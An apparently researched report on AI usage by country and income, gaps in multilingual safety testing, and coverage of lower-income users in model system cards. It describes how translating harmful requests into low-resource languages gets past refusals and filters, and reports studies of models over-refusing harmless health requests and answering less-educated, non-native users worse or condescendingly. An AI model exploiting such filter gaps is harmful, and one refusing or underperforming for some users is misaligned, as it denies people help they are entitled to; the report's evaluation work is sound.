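India is Claude's second-largest market by total use, but The Indian Express reports that it ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for more than half of India's use. Software-related occupations make up 45.2% of the tasks. The typical Indian user of Claude is therefore probably much better paid than the average Indian.

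Suppose that in a country of 100 people, five earn $20,000 a year and the other 95 earn $1,800. The average income is about $2,700. If only the five high earners use AI, the average user earns more than seven times the national average. AI use could double if those five used it twice as much, even if no low earner started using it. A report that use had doubled in a low-income country would be true, but readers couldn't tell from it whether any poor people used AI.

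Users may also have little income of their own. In India, people aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of consumer ChatGPT messages, and those aged 18 to 24 alone send nearly half, according to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026). Many in the younger group are probably students.

Coursework also explains part of Tunisia's surprisingly high score for Claude, 1.40. THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays* (2026) reports that coursework made up 51.5% of conversations there in May, compared with 16.5% worldwide. The share was 42.7% in April, so the time of year may also matter. A high score in a middle-income country can reflect heavy use for coursework and relatively little use at work.

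### Does any study measure income?

None of these three studies measures personal or household income. Chatterji and colleagues came closest, using education and employment details that a data company found in public sources for about 130,000 users. Only about 40,000 of them had usable occupation data. The researchers caution that this group may not be typical. An office worker is more likely than a street vendor to have a public record of their job.

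Within this group, 57% of messages from people in computer-related jobs were about work, compared with 40% from people in non-professional jobs. Better-educated users also sent more messages about work. These results suggest that AI helps professionals more at work, but occupation and education are only rough guides to income. The study also covers only people who already use ChatGPT, so it can't show whether low earners are less likely to start.

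Anthropic estimates wages from the occupation it matches to each task, using American pay data. If a shopkeeper in Lagos asks for a marketing plan, Anthropic may treat the conversation as the work of a marketing manager who earns $80 an hour. In June, Anthropic concluded that its newest users bring lower-wage tasks, but those users aren't necessarily poorer.

The survey in Anthropic's June edition could have filled this gap, but the published analysis compares respondents by their country's income. People in high-income countries put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower. Only 12% of respondents were women, and few worked in transport, food service or construction.

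Independent surveys are better for finding out who is missing from the usage data because they can include people who don't use AI. Chatterji and colleagues cite surveys from the United States and Denmark which found that men, younger people and those with more education used generative AI more. The Danish researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard, linked survey answers to official labour-market records. Such records can include actual earnings, which makes linking them much better than guessing a wage from a conversation. This linking is harder in countries where many people work informally and have no official earnings record.

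### Each product shows a different economy

Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. This eightfold difference overstates the gap, because the first figure is a share of all messages and the second a share of work-related conversations. In July 2025, technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages. Programming's share of work use is therefore at least three times as high for Claude as for ChatGPT.

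Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that programming still made up only 4.6% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. This share may understate how many people program with OpenAI's models. Chatterji and colleagues suspected that programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents such as Codex, neither of which is in the data. Rediff reports that Codex use in India is almost three times the global average, so leaving Codex out distorts India's figures more than most.

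Work made up 32.2% of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans in September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. In Claude's chat and Cowork products, work made up 43.4% of conversations in May, according to THD. Both figures exclude most of what businesses build through the API. When Anthropic analysed a million API transcripts in 2025, it found that API customers had more specialised uses and automated more of their tasks than people who used the chat product.

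Differences in method also affect the results. Search Engine Journal compared the 2025 study, which put information-seeking at about 24% of ChatGPT use, with Signals for June 2025, which put it at 18.3%. Both used the same instructions to sort messages, but their samples followed different rules, which may explain the gap. A change of a few percentage points between two reports is therefore weak evidence that a sector's use has changed.

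### Farms, informal work and public services

These studies show very little about agriculture. The ChatGPT study combines farm workers with clerks, cooks, drivers and other non-professional workers in its charts by occupation. The American job classification it uses counts people who run farms as managers.

Anthropic's country data give a rough upper limit on farm labour's share of Claude use. El Observador lists the eight largest occupational groups by Claude use in Uruguay, a major agricultural exporter. Farm labour is not among them, so its share must be below the 4.6% of the smallest group listed, architecture and engineering. Farmers may still use another AI product, or get advice from an app built on a model.

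A developer may also fail to recognise farm work. OpenAI uses a model to classify whether each message is likely to be about work. If someone asks why their tomato leaves are turning yellow, the question doesn't show whether they are a gardener or a farmer who depends on the crop.

**Informal work** is hard to identify for the same reason. A woman who sells food from home may ask for a recipe, a price and a friendly message to a customer. Only the price and the message look like work, and the message could look personal. Both companies also sort tasks using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which fits a salaried office job better than a mixture of casual jobs.

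Some **public services** are more visible. Education accounted for 12.1% of Claude use in Uruguay, and the ChatGPT study reports separately on the activities of teachers and health professionals. But these categories include private schools and clinics, so they don't measure public services. The ChatGPT study and Signals also miss staff whose employer provides an enterprise account. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that leaving out its education products understates educational use. If a ministry builds a chatbot for the public on top of a model, the people who use it are missing too.

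### Which gaps could developers close?

Privacy is the developers' main reason for these limits, and some of the rules are clearly necessary. People who delete a conversation or opt out of training have good reason to expect that nobody will study their messages. Chatterji and colleagues could publish results only for groups of at least 100 users. This rule left out most of the detail on legal and food-service workers, for whom the researchers could rank only one work activity.

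As a further protection, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts in Signals, which makes it hard to learn anything about a particular message from the published figures. Noise of a few messages hardly affects a count of 20,000 but makes a count of five useless. OpenAI could not publish reliable figures for very small groups without weakening this protection.

Some other users are left out for reasons that have little to do with privacy. The 2025 study excluded logged-out users because their messages were available only from March 2025, and the researchers wanted consistent data for the whole period. Newer editions could include them.

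Even when a developer has to exclude a group, it could publish the group's size, which would let readers judge how much the exclusion could matter without exposing anyone. Let *x* be the share of counted messages that are about work and *e* the share of all messages that the study excludes. If none of the excluded messages are about work, the true share is (1 − *e*) × *x*. If all of them are, it is (1 − *e*) × *x* + *e*. With 32.2% of counted messages about work and a hypothetical exclusion rate of 10%, the true share would be between 29% and 39%.

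Several other changes would also carry little risk:

- OpenAI could publish an index of use per person for each country, as Anthropic does, along with the ranks.
- Developers could combine a year of data for small countries. A country with 100 messages in a monthly sample would have about 1,200 over a year, which would cut the margin of error on a 30% share from about 9 points to under 3.
- They could report free and paid use separately for groups of countries with similar incomes.
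- Anthropic could ask about household income in its survey, in broad bands, and link the answers to usage as it already does with occupation.
- Companies that build products on a model could report how many users they have in each country.

Outside researchers could investigate the sectors that developers neglect. OpenAI lets anyone download and reuse the Signals data, but researchers have to work with the categories OpenAI chose. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement. Three research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the combined results without seeing individual conversations. A group that studies farming or public health could use the same arrangement to look for questions that a general category hides.

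## Which languages do the safety tests cover?

Models can hold a conversation in dozens of languages, but a system card may name only a few for its safety tests. Some people may therefore be using a model in a language that its developer never tested for safety. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual and adds that "Output quality varies by language." People who use Claude in languages other than English need to know whether its safety also varies.

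A reader can check this by listing the main kinds of test in a card and noting which languages the developer names for each. Where it names none, the right entry is "not stated". The company may still have tested in languages other than English without reporting it, but a reader can't rely on unreported tests as evidence that a model is safe in Hindi, for example.

### Seven languages for the easier tests

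The table gives scores from the Fable 5.1 card. Each score is the share of acceptable answers, first from the model alone and then from the Claude app, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions.

| Test | Languages | Model alone | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU | | |
| Harmful requests, one message | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | 94.67% | 99.53% |
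| Child safety, one message | "All tested languages" | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, long conversation | Not stated with the results | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, one message | "All tested languages" | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversation | Not stated with the results | 60% | 94% |
| Weapons and hacking | Not stated in the card's summary | | |

"All tested languages" presumably means the same seven. They don't include Spanish, the main language of Uruguay and Peru, where people use Claude more than expected for the population size. Portuguese, Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili are missing too. All seven tested languages have plenty of training text, so the results can't show how the model behaves in a low-resource language, one with little available text, however many people speak it.

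The card is most specific about languages for the tests that the model nearly always passes. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, the model alone gave a harmless answer 99.30% of the time. In long conversations on the subject, it behaved appropriately in only 60%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and the results don't identify a language. The two scores use different grading rules, so they can't be compared exactly, but the model clearly fails more often in long conversations.

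Long conversations are also harder to test in several languages. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of an imaginary user, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. In Korean, the result would depend both on how the tested model responds and on how well Opus 4.6 imitates a distressed Korean speaker.

Language matters less when a weapons or hacking test aims to find the limit of what a model can do. Developers can reasonably run such a test in the model's strongest language, usually English, because an attacker can translate the answers. Language matters more in tests of refusals and filters, because an attacker will look for the language in which those safeguards are weakest.

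Influence operations are an exception, because propaganda has to be convincing in its audience's language. Anthropic's new test of long conversations about such operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. One scenario involves adapting a government's narrative for new audiences, so testing it only in English would miss much of the task.

### Knowledge and safety can move apart

Developers often support claims about other languages with scores on general-knowledge tests. GMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Its public version covers 42 languages. MILU covers ten Indian languages and English. OpenAI has published its own version of MMLU, which professional translators put into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba.

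A good score on such a test shows that a model can read a question and pick the right answer. To respond safely, the model also has to recognize when a request is dangerous, or when the person making it is in danger, and act on that. Developers train this behavior in a separate stage, by rewarding the model for good answers to harmful or sensitive requests. If most of those examples are in English, the model may learn the behavior less reliably in other languages.

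Several research groups found in 2023 that models would often answer a harmful request they had refused in English if it was translated into a low-resource language such as Zulu. The models had learned enough of the language to help, but their training to refuse had carried over poorly.

A model can become more dangerous as it gets better at a language in which its refusals are weak. A model that barely understands Zulu will give a confused answer when asked in Zulu how to make a weapon. If its Zulu improves but its refusals in Zulu don't, it will give usable instructions.

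Capability and safety scores can also move in opposite directions within one set of languages. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but its share of harmless answers across the seven languages fell from 97.09% to 94.67%.

A model could give accurate answers in French and still be too willing to help a French speaker do harm. The contents of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 list a section on "Multilingual factual honesty" separately from the tests of harmful requests.

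### How large is the gap now?

Little safety research covers languages other than English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from major language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. They found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research was growing, and even widely used languages with plenty of available text got little attention. Researchers rarely studied another language by itself, and those who worked only in English often didn't say so. The same habit may explain some of the "not stated" entries in system cards.

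*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the broadest official test so far, by the international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and both an AI model and people graded the answers.

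The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the exercise shows that differences exist more reliably than it shows how large they are in a current frontier model. A company may have reduced the differences by training a new model with more examples in other languages.

For models from 2026, some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests and is reassuring. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports "minimal differences" across the seven languages in how the model handled harmful requests. Overall, 97.84% of the model's answers were harmless. These tests measured safety directly in each language, so they support the claim of a small gap much better than a knowledge score would.

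It supports that claim only for single messages in those seven languages. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time on requests about illegal drugs, but its overall score was close to 98%. An average could hide a bad result in one language in the same way.

The Fable 5.1 card gives a single score for all seven languages together. If each language contributes an equal share of the requests, simple arithmetic shows what that score leaves open. The model alone gave a harmful answer 5.33% of the time. If the rate was 4% in six of the languages, the rate in the seventh was

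7 × 5.33% − 6 × 4% = 13.3%

In the Claude app, the overall failure rate was 0.47%, so even if every failure was in one language, that language's rate would be about 3.3%. This rules out a very large gap among these seven languages in the app, but not in the model alone. Many people outside the richest countries use a model through another company's app, which may not include Anthropic's safety instructions.

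Splitting the results also makes them less precise. The margin of error for the model alone was 0.73 percentage points across all seven languages. With a seventh of the data, the margin for one language would be about √7 (2.6) times as wide, or roughly 1.9 points. The test also covers 16 subjects, so the margin for each of the 112 combinations of subject and language would be nearly 8 points. Anthropic would probably need more prompts to make a firm statement about, say, drug questions in Hindi.

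Publishing the results by language should still be easy, because the company already has them. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on harmful requests, and Anthropic used a breakdown by subject to explain that the drop came mainly from requests about illegal drugs. A breakdown by language would let readers check whether one language accounts for a decline.

### What translation loses

Developers can produce a test in another language by translating an English one or by having native speakers write a new one. Translation is cheaper and makes results easier to compare across languages, because each language gets the same requests. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Arabic, the language is the likely reason.

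A translated test contains only the dangers that someone thought of in English, so it can miss dangers specific to other languages. Yong and colleagues complain that researchers rarely study other languages in their own right. Their complaint applies to translated tests, which treat Arabic or Telugu as another version of English.

Idioms are the most obvious problem with translated tests. An English speaker who writes "I don't want to be here anymore" may be thinking of suicide. A literal translation may sound like a wish to leave the room, so a model that misses the danger has failed a question that no native speaker would have asked. Speakers of the other language also have their own indirect ways of talking about suicide, which a translated test won't include.

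**Slurs and calls to violence** take their meaning from local history. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, propagandists called Tutsi people *inyenzi* ("cockroaches") and used the word for "work" to mean killing. Translated into English, a sentence about getting to work on the cockroaches sounds like pest control. A test first written in English would probably not include such a sentence, and a model or filter trained mostly on English might not recognise it as a call to violence.

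**Local law** can change which answer is safe. How to get abortion pills is an ordinary medical question in some countries, but in others the answer could put the user at risk of prosecution. Some countries treat attempted suicide as a crime, so advice to call the police may put a person in more danger. Anthropic trains Claude to direct people in distress to helplines, professionals, friends or family, but an American helpline number is little use to someone in Kenya, even if the answer is in perfect Kiswahili.

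Translators also tend to write in a standard form of the language. Someone in Delhi may type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English, and an Egyptian may write in dialect rather than formal Arabic. A model could pass a test in formal Hindi and still misread the messages people actually send.

The same problem affects knowledge tests. Singh, Romanou and colleagues, who created GMMLU, found that 28% of the original English questions required knowledge specific to a culture. About 85% of the questions that required knowledge of geography were about North America or Europe. A model can do well on the Bengali version without knowing much about Bangladesh. MILU has an advantage here because it uses many questions from Indian regional exams.

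Scores on tests written by native speakers are hard to compare across languages. If Korean and Arabic speakers write different questions, one set may be harder, so a lower score in Arabic doesn't prove that the model is less safe in that language. A developer needs translated prompts to compare languages, and prompts written by native speakers to find dangers that the translated ones miss. It should report the results for each kind of prompt separately.

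The Fable 5.1 card gives little detail about where the prompts in its seven languages came from. Anthropic refers readers to the Opus 5 card for most of the method, so that is the place to check whether native speakers wrote or reviewed the prompts.

### Graders that miss harm in other languages

A test in many languages produces thousands of answers, and developers use AI models to grade most of them. If the grader understands one language less well than another, its grading errors can hide a real difference in safety between the two languages or make one appear where none exists.

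Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in English and 10% in Telugu. The grader catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 45% in Telugu, and never flags a harmless one. The measured rate is therefore 4.5% in both languages, and the developer concludes that there is no gap.

A grader's mistakes can just as easily make a model look much worse in one language than it is. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are truly harmful in both English and Telugu, and the grader catches 90% of them in each language, but it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in English and 5% in Telugu. The reported rates are then about 5.5% in English and 9% in Telugu.

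The network of safety institutes compared its AI grader's grades with human ones and found that the AI grader's reliability varied. It recommended testing the AI grader's instructions more thoroughly and giving human graders clearer guidelines, because people who speak the same language can also disagree about what counts as harmful.

Some developers may try to avoid the problem by translating each answer into English before grading it. But this reintroduces the losses described above, since translation may turn a slur into an ordinary insult.

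The best check on an AI grader is to have native speakers grade a random sample of answers in each language without seeing the AI's verdict. The sample has to include answers the AI passed as well as those it flagged, or it can't reveal harm the AI missed. The report should give the rate of agreement for each language, because a grader that works well in English and French can have a high average and still be unreliable in Telugu.

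### Filters trained mostly on English

Anthropic ran its tests of harmful requests in seven languages without its production filters, so the results don't show whether the filters work in those languages.

The outside tests of Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards were closer to what an attacker would face. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to pursue 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two. Anthropic doesn't name a language in its description of either test, so readers can't assume that either result holds outside English.

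Different kinds of filter probably fail in different ways. According to Mowshowitz's review of Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's filters include regular expressions, which search for fixed patterns of text; classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories; and probes, which look for signs of danger in the model's internal activity.

A fixed pattern will miss a word in another language or alphabet unless someone adds it. A classifier can recognise a similar meaning in different words, but how well depends on its training. Probes may work best across languages if the model represents an idea in much the same way in all of them, but a developer would still have to test each language.

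For weapons and hacking, the developer should report the lowest rate for any language it tested, rather than an average across languages. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests in English and 80% in other languages, and 10% of the test requests are in other languages. Its average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%, but an attacker who learns of the weakness can translate every request and face a filter that catches only 80%. For mental health, the average matters more, because people in distress write in their own language and don't look for one where the safeguards are weakest.

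Filters can also block harmless requests. A classifier trained on little Kiswahili may block a nurse's question about treating a disease because it detects the disease's name but misses the context. Across the seven languages, Fable 5.1 itself refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test and 0.34% in the Claude app, but those figures also exclude the production filters. Anthropic's figure of 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 would be more useful to a Kiswahili speaker if the company split it by language.

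OpenAI offers models that other companies can use to build their own filters. Its *Technical Report* (2025) on two of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, covers multilingual performance in less than a page. In a section like this, readers should check whether the test measures how well a model sorts harmful content from harmless content or only its general knowledge.

Changes made after testing can also reopen a gap. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. If a company makes such a correction with English examples, it needs to retest in other languages to know whether the correction works there.

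### What would show that the gap has narrowed?

Developers can plausibly argue that newer models are safer across languages. The models handle more languages, so they are better at recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Companies can also use them to write safety training examples in languages where examples are scarce. The result for Mythos Preview fits this argument, at least for seven well-resourced languages.

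Safety scores don't always improve, though. Mowshowitz noticed that some of Mythos 5.2's harmlessness scores had slipped, although most were still very high. A model can likewise get worse at handling harmful requests in one language while its average improves.

To show that a gap between languages has narrowed, a developer would have to run the old and new models on the same prompts and publish the failure rates for each language. Readers need both models' rates because the difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions, as with the gap in adoption between countries. If failures fell from 4% to 1% in English and from 12% to 6% in Swahili, the difference would shrink from 8 percentage points to 5, but Swahili speakers would go from getting harmful answers three times as often as English speakers to getting them six times as often.

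A card would also need to report:

- the languages and number of prompts for each test, including long conversations and mental health
- whether native speakers wrote the prompts, or who translated them and who checked the translation
- how often the AI grader agreed with native speakers in each language
- how many harmful requests the filters missed and how many harmless ones they blocked, by language
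- results for some low-resource languages, chosen before the test

The number of prompts matters because failures are now fairly rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate in English and a 2% rate in Swahili, a developer would need about 2,300 independent prompts in each language. Testing every language at this scale would be expensive, but a company could test the languages its customers use most and a few low-resource ones. It could change the low-resource languages with each release, but would have to keep some languages the same to measure progress.

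## Do the safety tests cover lower-income users and the sectors they rely on?

People who write to a chatbot in the same language can still get answers of different quality. A lawyer may pay for a better model, while a market trader uses the free plan. A mistake could also do the trader more harm, because she may have no doctor or accountant to check an answer with.

### Free and paid plans

Since October 2026, ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan have run on GPT-6 Luna and its other paid plans on GPT-6 Sol, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Luna for free and Go users and with GPT-5.6 Sol for other subscribers.

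OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presented the August change as wider access, because free users also got unlimited text chats and a button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the model it replaced. OpenAI's published scores on HealthBench, its test of health answers, support both points.

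| Test (score out of 100) | Old model | Luna, free | Sol, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' uses | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Free users got a better model than before, but paying users gained more, especially on the clinicians' test.

OpenAI also tested the models on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that Luna, the free model, gave 62% fewer answers with a factual error than the old model, and Sol, the paid one, gave 68% fewer. For every 100 faulty answers from the old model, Luna therefore gives 38 and Sol gives 32, so free users get about 19% more faulty answers than subscribers on these prompts. On two other sets of factual prompts, Luna cut errors by roughly 30% and Sol by roughly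 60%, which leaves about 70 errors against 40, or about 75% more for free users. All three sets consist of hard cases, so these aren't error rates for ordinary use.

The gap in health scores may have been temporary. In OpenAI's September tests, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional. But ordinary chat uses the October versions, and OpenAI lists a further addendum for Luna dated October 29, so a free user needs to read the newer documents.

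### How full is the report on the free model?

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 focuses on two main models and has the tests of the others in an appendix. The tests of GPT-6 Luna are also in an appendix, but a detailed one that covers harmful requests, users under 18, mental health, factual errors, jailbreaks and deception.

| Test in the September appendix | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
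| Resisted jailbreaks about severe biological harm | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Resisted jailbreaks about moderate violence | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Resisted jailbreaks about hacking | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Refused harmless biology requests | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Replay of coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol | No result given |
| Ability to control its written reasoning | Tested | Omitted, as in earlier cards |

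The two missing results matter less to the trader than to people who worry about an AI agent escaping control. OpenAI also skipped its most demanding biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones, and this was a reasonable way to save effort.

The refusals matter more to her. GPT-5.6 Luna refused 1.1% of the harmless biology requests, so the rate nearly quadrupled with GPT-6. OpenAI calls the increase modest, and the test doesn't include production filters. OpenAI also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's good jailbreak scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. When the model refuses a health question, a user who has no doctor to ask instead may get no answer.

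Free users can also lose a safeguard that no benchmark measures. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to its reasoning model. OpenAI had been sending sensitive or emotional conversations there because the reasoning model handled them better. It said GPT-5.2 Instant had improved enough to handle them. A reader would need both models' scores on the same sensitive conversations to check that claim.

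Tom's Guide's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the model became the default on Anthropic's paid plans in September and that free accounts can't use it. Its system card therefore doesn't describe what free users get. Anthropic also publishes full cards for some of its less capable models. For Sonnet 5, it reports results on user wellbeing and bias similar to those of its earlier models. Free users can check which model their plan runs and then read that model's card.

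### Old phones and shared accounts

Developers test models, but many safeguards depend on the user's account. For example, OpenAI applies stricter rules when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. It also combines warning signs from several conversations and may restrict or ban an account that shows a pattern of misuse.

All three assume that one account belongs to one person. If a mother and her teenage son share an account, the system may treat him as an adult. It may also connect his questions about self-harm with her questions about medicine, or cut off both for what one of them did. A developer could test this by mixing conversations from imaginary family members in one account and checking whether the safeguards still work.

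The model a user gets can depend on their device. Tom's Guide reports that when GPT-6 Luna came out in September, free users could reach it through the desktop app, which people who own only a phone can't use. Since October, ChatGPT has answered some questions with charts, forms and buttons, and OpenAI admits there is "still work ahead" on the model's design judgement. It would be useful to know whether a safety warning still appears, and appears first, on a small or outdated screen.

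### Answers that depend on who is asking

Even people using the same model may get different answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) with three models of the time: GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small open-weight model Llama 3-8B. They put a short description of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. As a control, the models also answered every question without a description.

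The questions came from two public sets. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and the researchers took 1,000 school science questions from SciQ. Since the right answer to a science question doesn't depend on who asks it, any consistent difference from the control is a fault.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On SciQ, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, but GPT-4's small declines could have been chance. Accuracy dropped most for users who had little schooling and were also non-native speakers.

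Country of origin mattered less when the imaginary users were well educated than when they had little education. Among the well-educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference between those from the United States, Iran and China, but Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets.

Refusals varied even more between the models:

| Model | Refused with no description | Refused less educated, non-native users |
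|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Claude sometimes told a user that a question was outside their life experience, though it answered the same question correctly for others. It refused to answer some questions for less educated users from Iran or Russia, on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and women's health. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

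Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. People who rate answers may prefer ones that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to tell less knowledgeable users what they expect to hear. Training may also discourage a model from answering when the user seems at risk of misunderstanding. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

It also exaggerates how users present themselves. Another AI model wrote most of the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures. Few people write a paragraph about their village before asking a science question. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have the same facts, and a user's spelling and grammar can suggest their education.

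No one appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models, so we don't know how much of the problem remains. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. This is encouraging, but an overall rate can't show whether refusals still fall mostly on one group. An ordinary bias test might also miss the problem, since a model can describe every group fairly and still give worse answers to users from one of them.

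The experiment would be easy to repeat. Testing five descriptions on 1,817 questions in four runs would produce about 36,000 short answers, which a computer can grade against the existing answer key. A better version would use real messages, shared with consent, from people with different levels of schooling, and ask for full answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

### How an average hides a group

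Suppose that 2% of users get a bad answer 10% of the time and everyone else gets one 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%

The small group's failure rate is ten times that of other users, and it accounts for about 17% of all failures, but a reader who sees only the overall rate of 1.18% would probably think the model works well for everyone. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, so 2% of them would be more than 24 million people.

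Testing the small group separately is far more effective here than running a bigger test across all users, which may still miss the problem. If a developer samples 10,000 conversations from all users, the margin of error on the overall failure rate is about 0.2 percentage points. The small group raises that rate by only 0.18 points, from 1% to 1.18%, so the developer couldn't tell from the overall rate whether the group had a problem. If it instead tested 500 conversations from the group alone, it would expect about 50 failures, compared with 5 at the normal rate.

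The average can also improve while the group's results get worse. Suppose a new model fails 0.8% of the time for most users but 15% of the time for the small group. The overall rate falls to about 1.08%, so the developer can truthfully report an improvement.

To report results by group, a developer has to know which group each user belongs to, and many users would rightly object to a company guessing their income or education. The developer can instead recruit volunteers, or invent test users as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did. It can also report results by subscription plan, which it already knows.

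### Health, law and other sectors

The trader is likely to need advice on certain subjects, and OpenAI's tests cover some of them much better than others. The table lists the closest tests in OpenAI's August card.

| Sector | Closest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Health | HealthBench, and long simulated conversations about mental health | Whether a person understands the advice and gets better |
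| Law and finance | Factual errors on difficult prompts, pooled with medical ones | A separate error rate for each subject |
| Education | Safety tests for users under 18 | Whether students learn |
| Farming and welfare services | General factual prompts from real conversations | Whether the prompts include these subjects, and how the model does on them |

An AI model with web access grades the answers for factual errors. This should work for well-documented subjects, but the rules for a local food programme may not be online, or may be out of date online. Counting errors also misses omissions, such as when a model explains a benefit correctly but doesn't mention that the deadline is tomorrow.

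Health has the most developed tests. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for judging the answers, and an AI model awards points for each criterion an answer meets, so a score of 53 doesn't mean that 53% of the answers were safe. One of HealthBench's themes is global health, which includes how well a model adapts its advice to places with fewer medical resources. OpenAI reports total scores in its 2026 cards, and readers would learn more about how its models serve poorer users if it also reported the score for that theme.

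Longer answers can meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length. An answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 46.8 before the adjustment, with answers that averaged 2,920 characters. The adjustment subtracts 920 ÷ 500 × 1.47, or about 2.7 points, which gives the published score of 44.1.

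In September, GPT-6 Luna scored 5.1 points higher than its predecessor on one of the two main health tests, HealthBench Professional, but 1.3 points lower on the other, HealthBench. GPT-6 Sol fell 3.8 points on HealthBench. OpenAI links the declines to much shorter answers, which covered fewer of the details that the doctors wanted. It recommends paying more attention to HealthBench Professional because HealthBench, the older test, is close to the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise.

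OpenAI may be right about the noise, but the Professional test covers what clinicians need. A parent alone with a sick child may not notice when a short answer leaves out a detail that a nurse could fill in, so a decline on the general test deserves attention even when the professional score rises.

A benchmark also can't show what people do with an answer. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, came closer to showing this. It covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it.

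This is much stronger evidence of usefulness than a HealthBench score, because it comes from real consultations in a lower-income country. But the patients of the two groups reported no clear difference in how they recovered. OpenAI was also studying its own technology, using an older model at a single chain of clinics that had trained its staff to use the tool. Above all, the warnings went to trained clinicians, who made the final decisions, so the study can't show what happens when a patient who can't afford the clinic asks ChatGPT instead.

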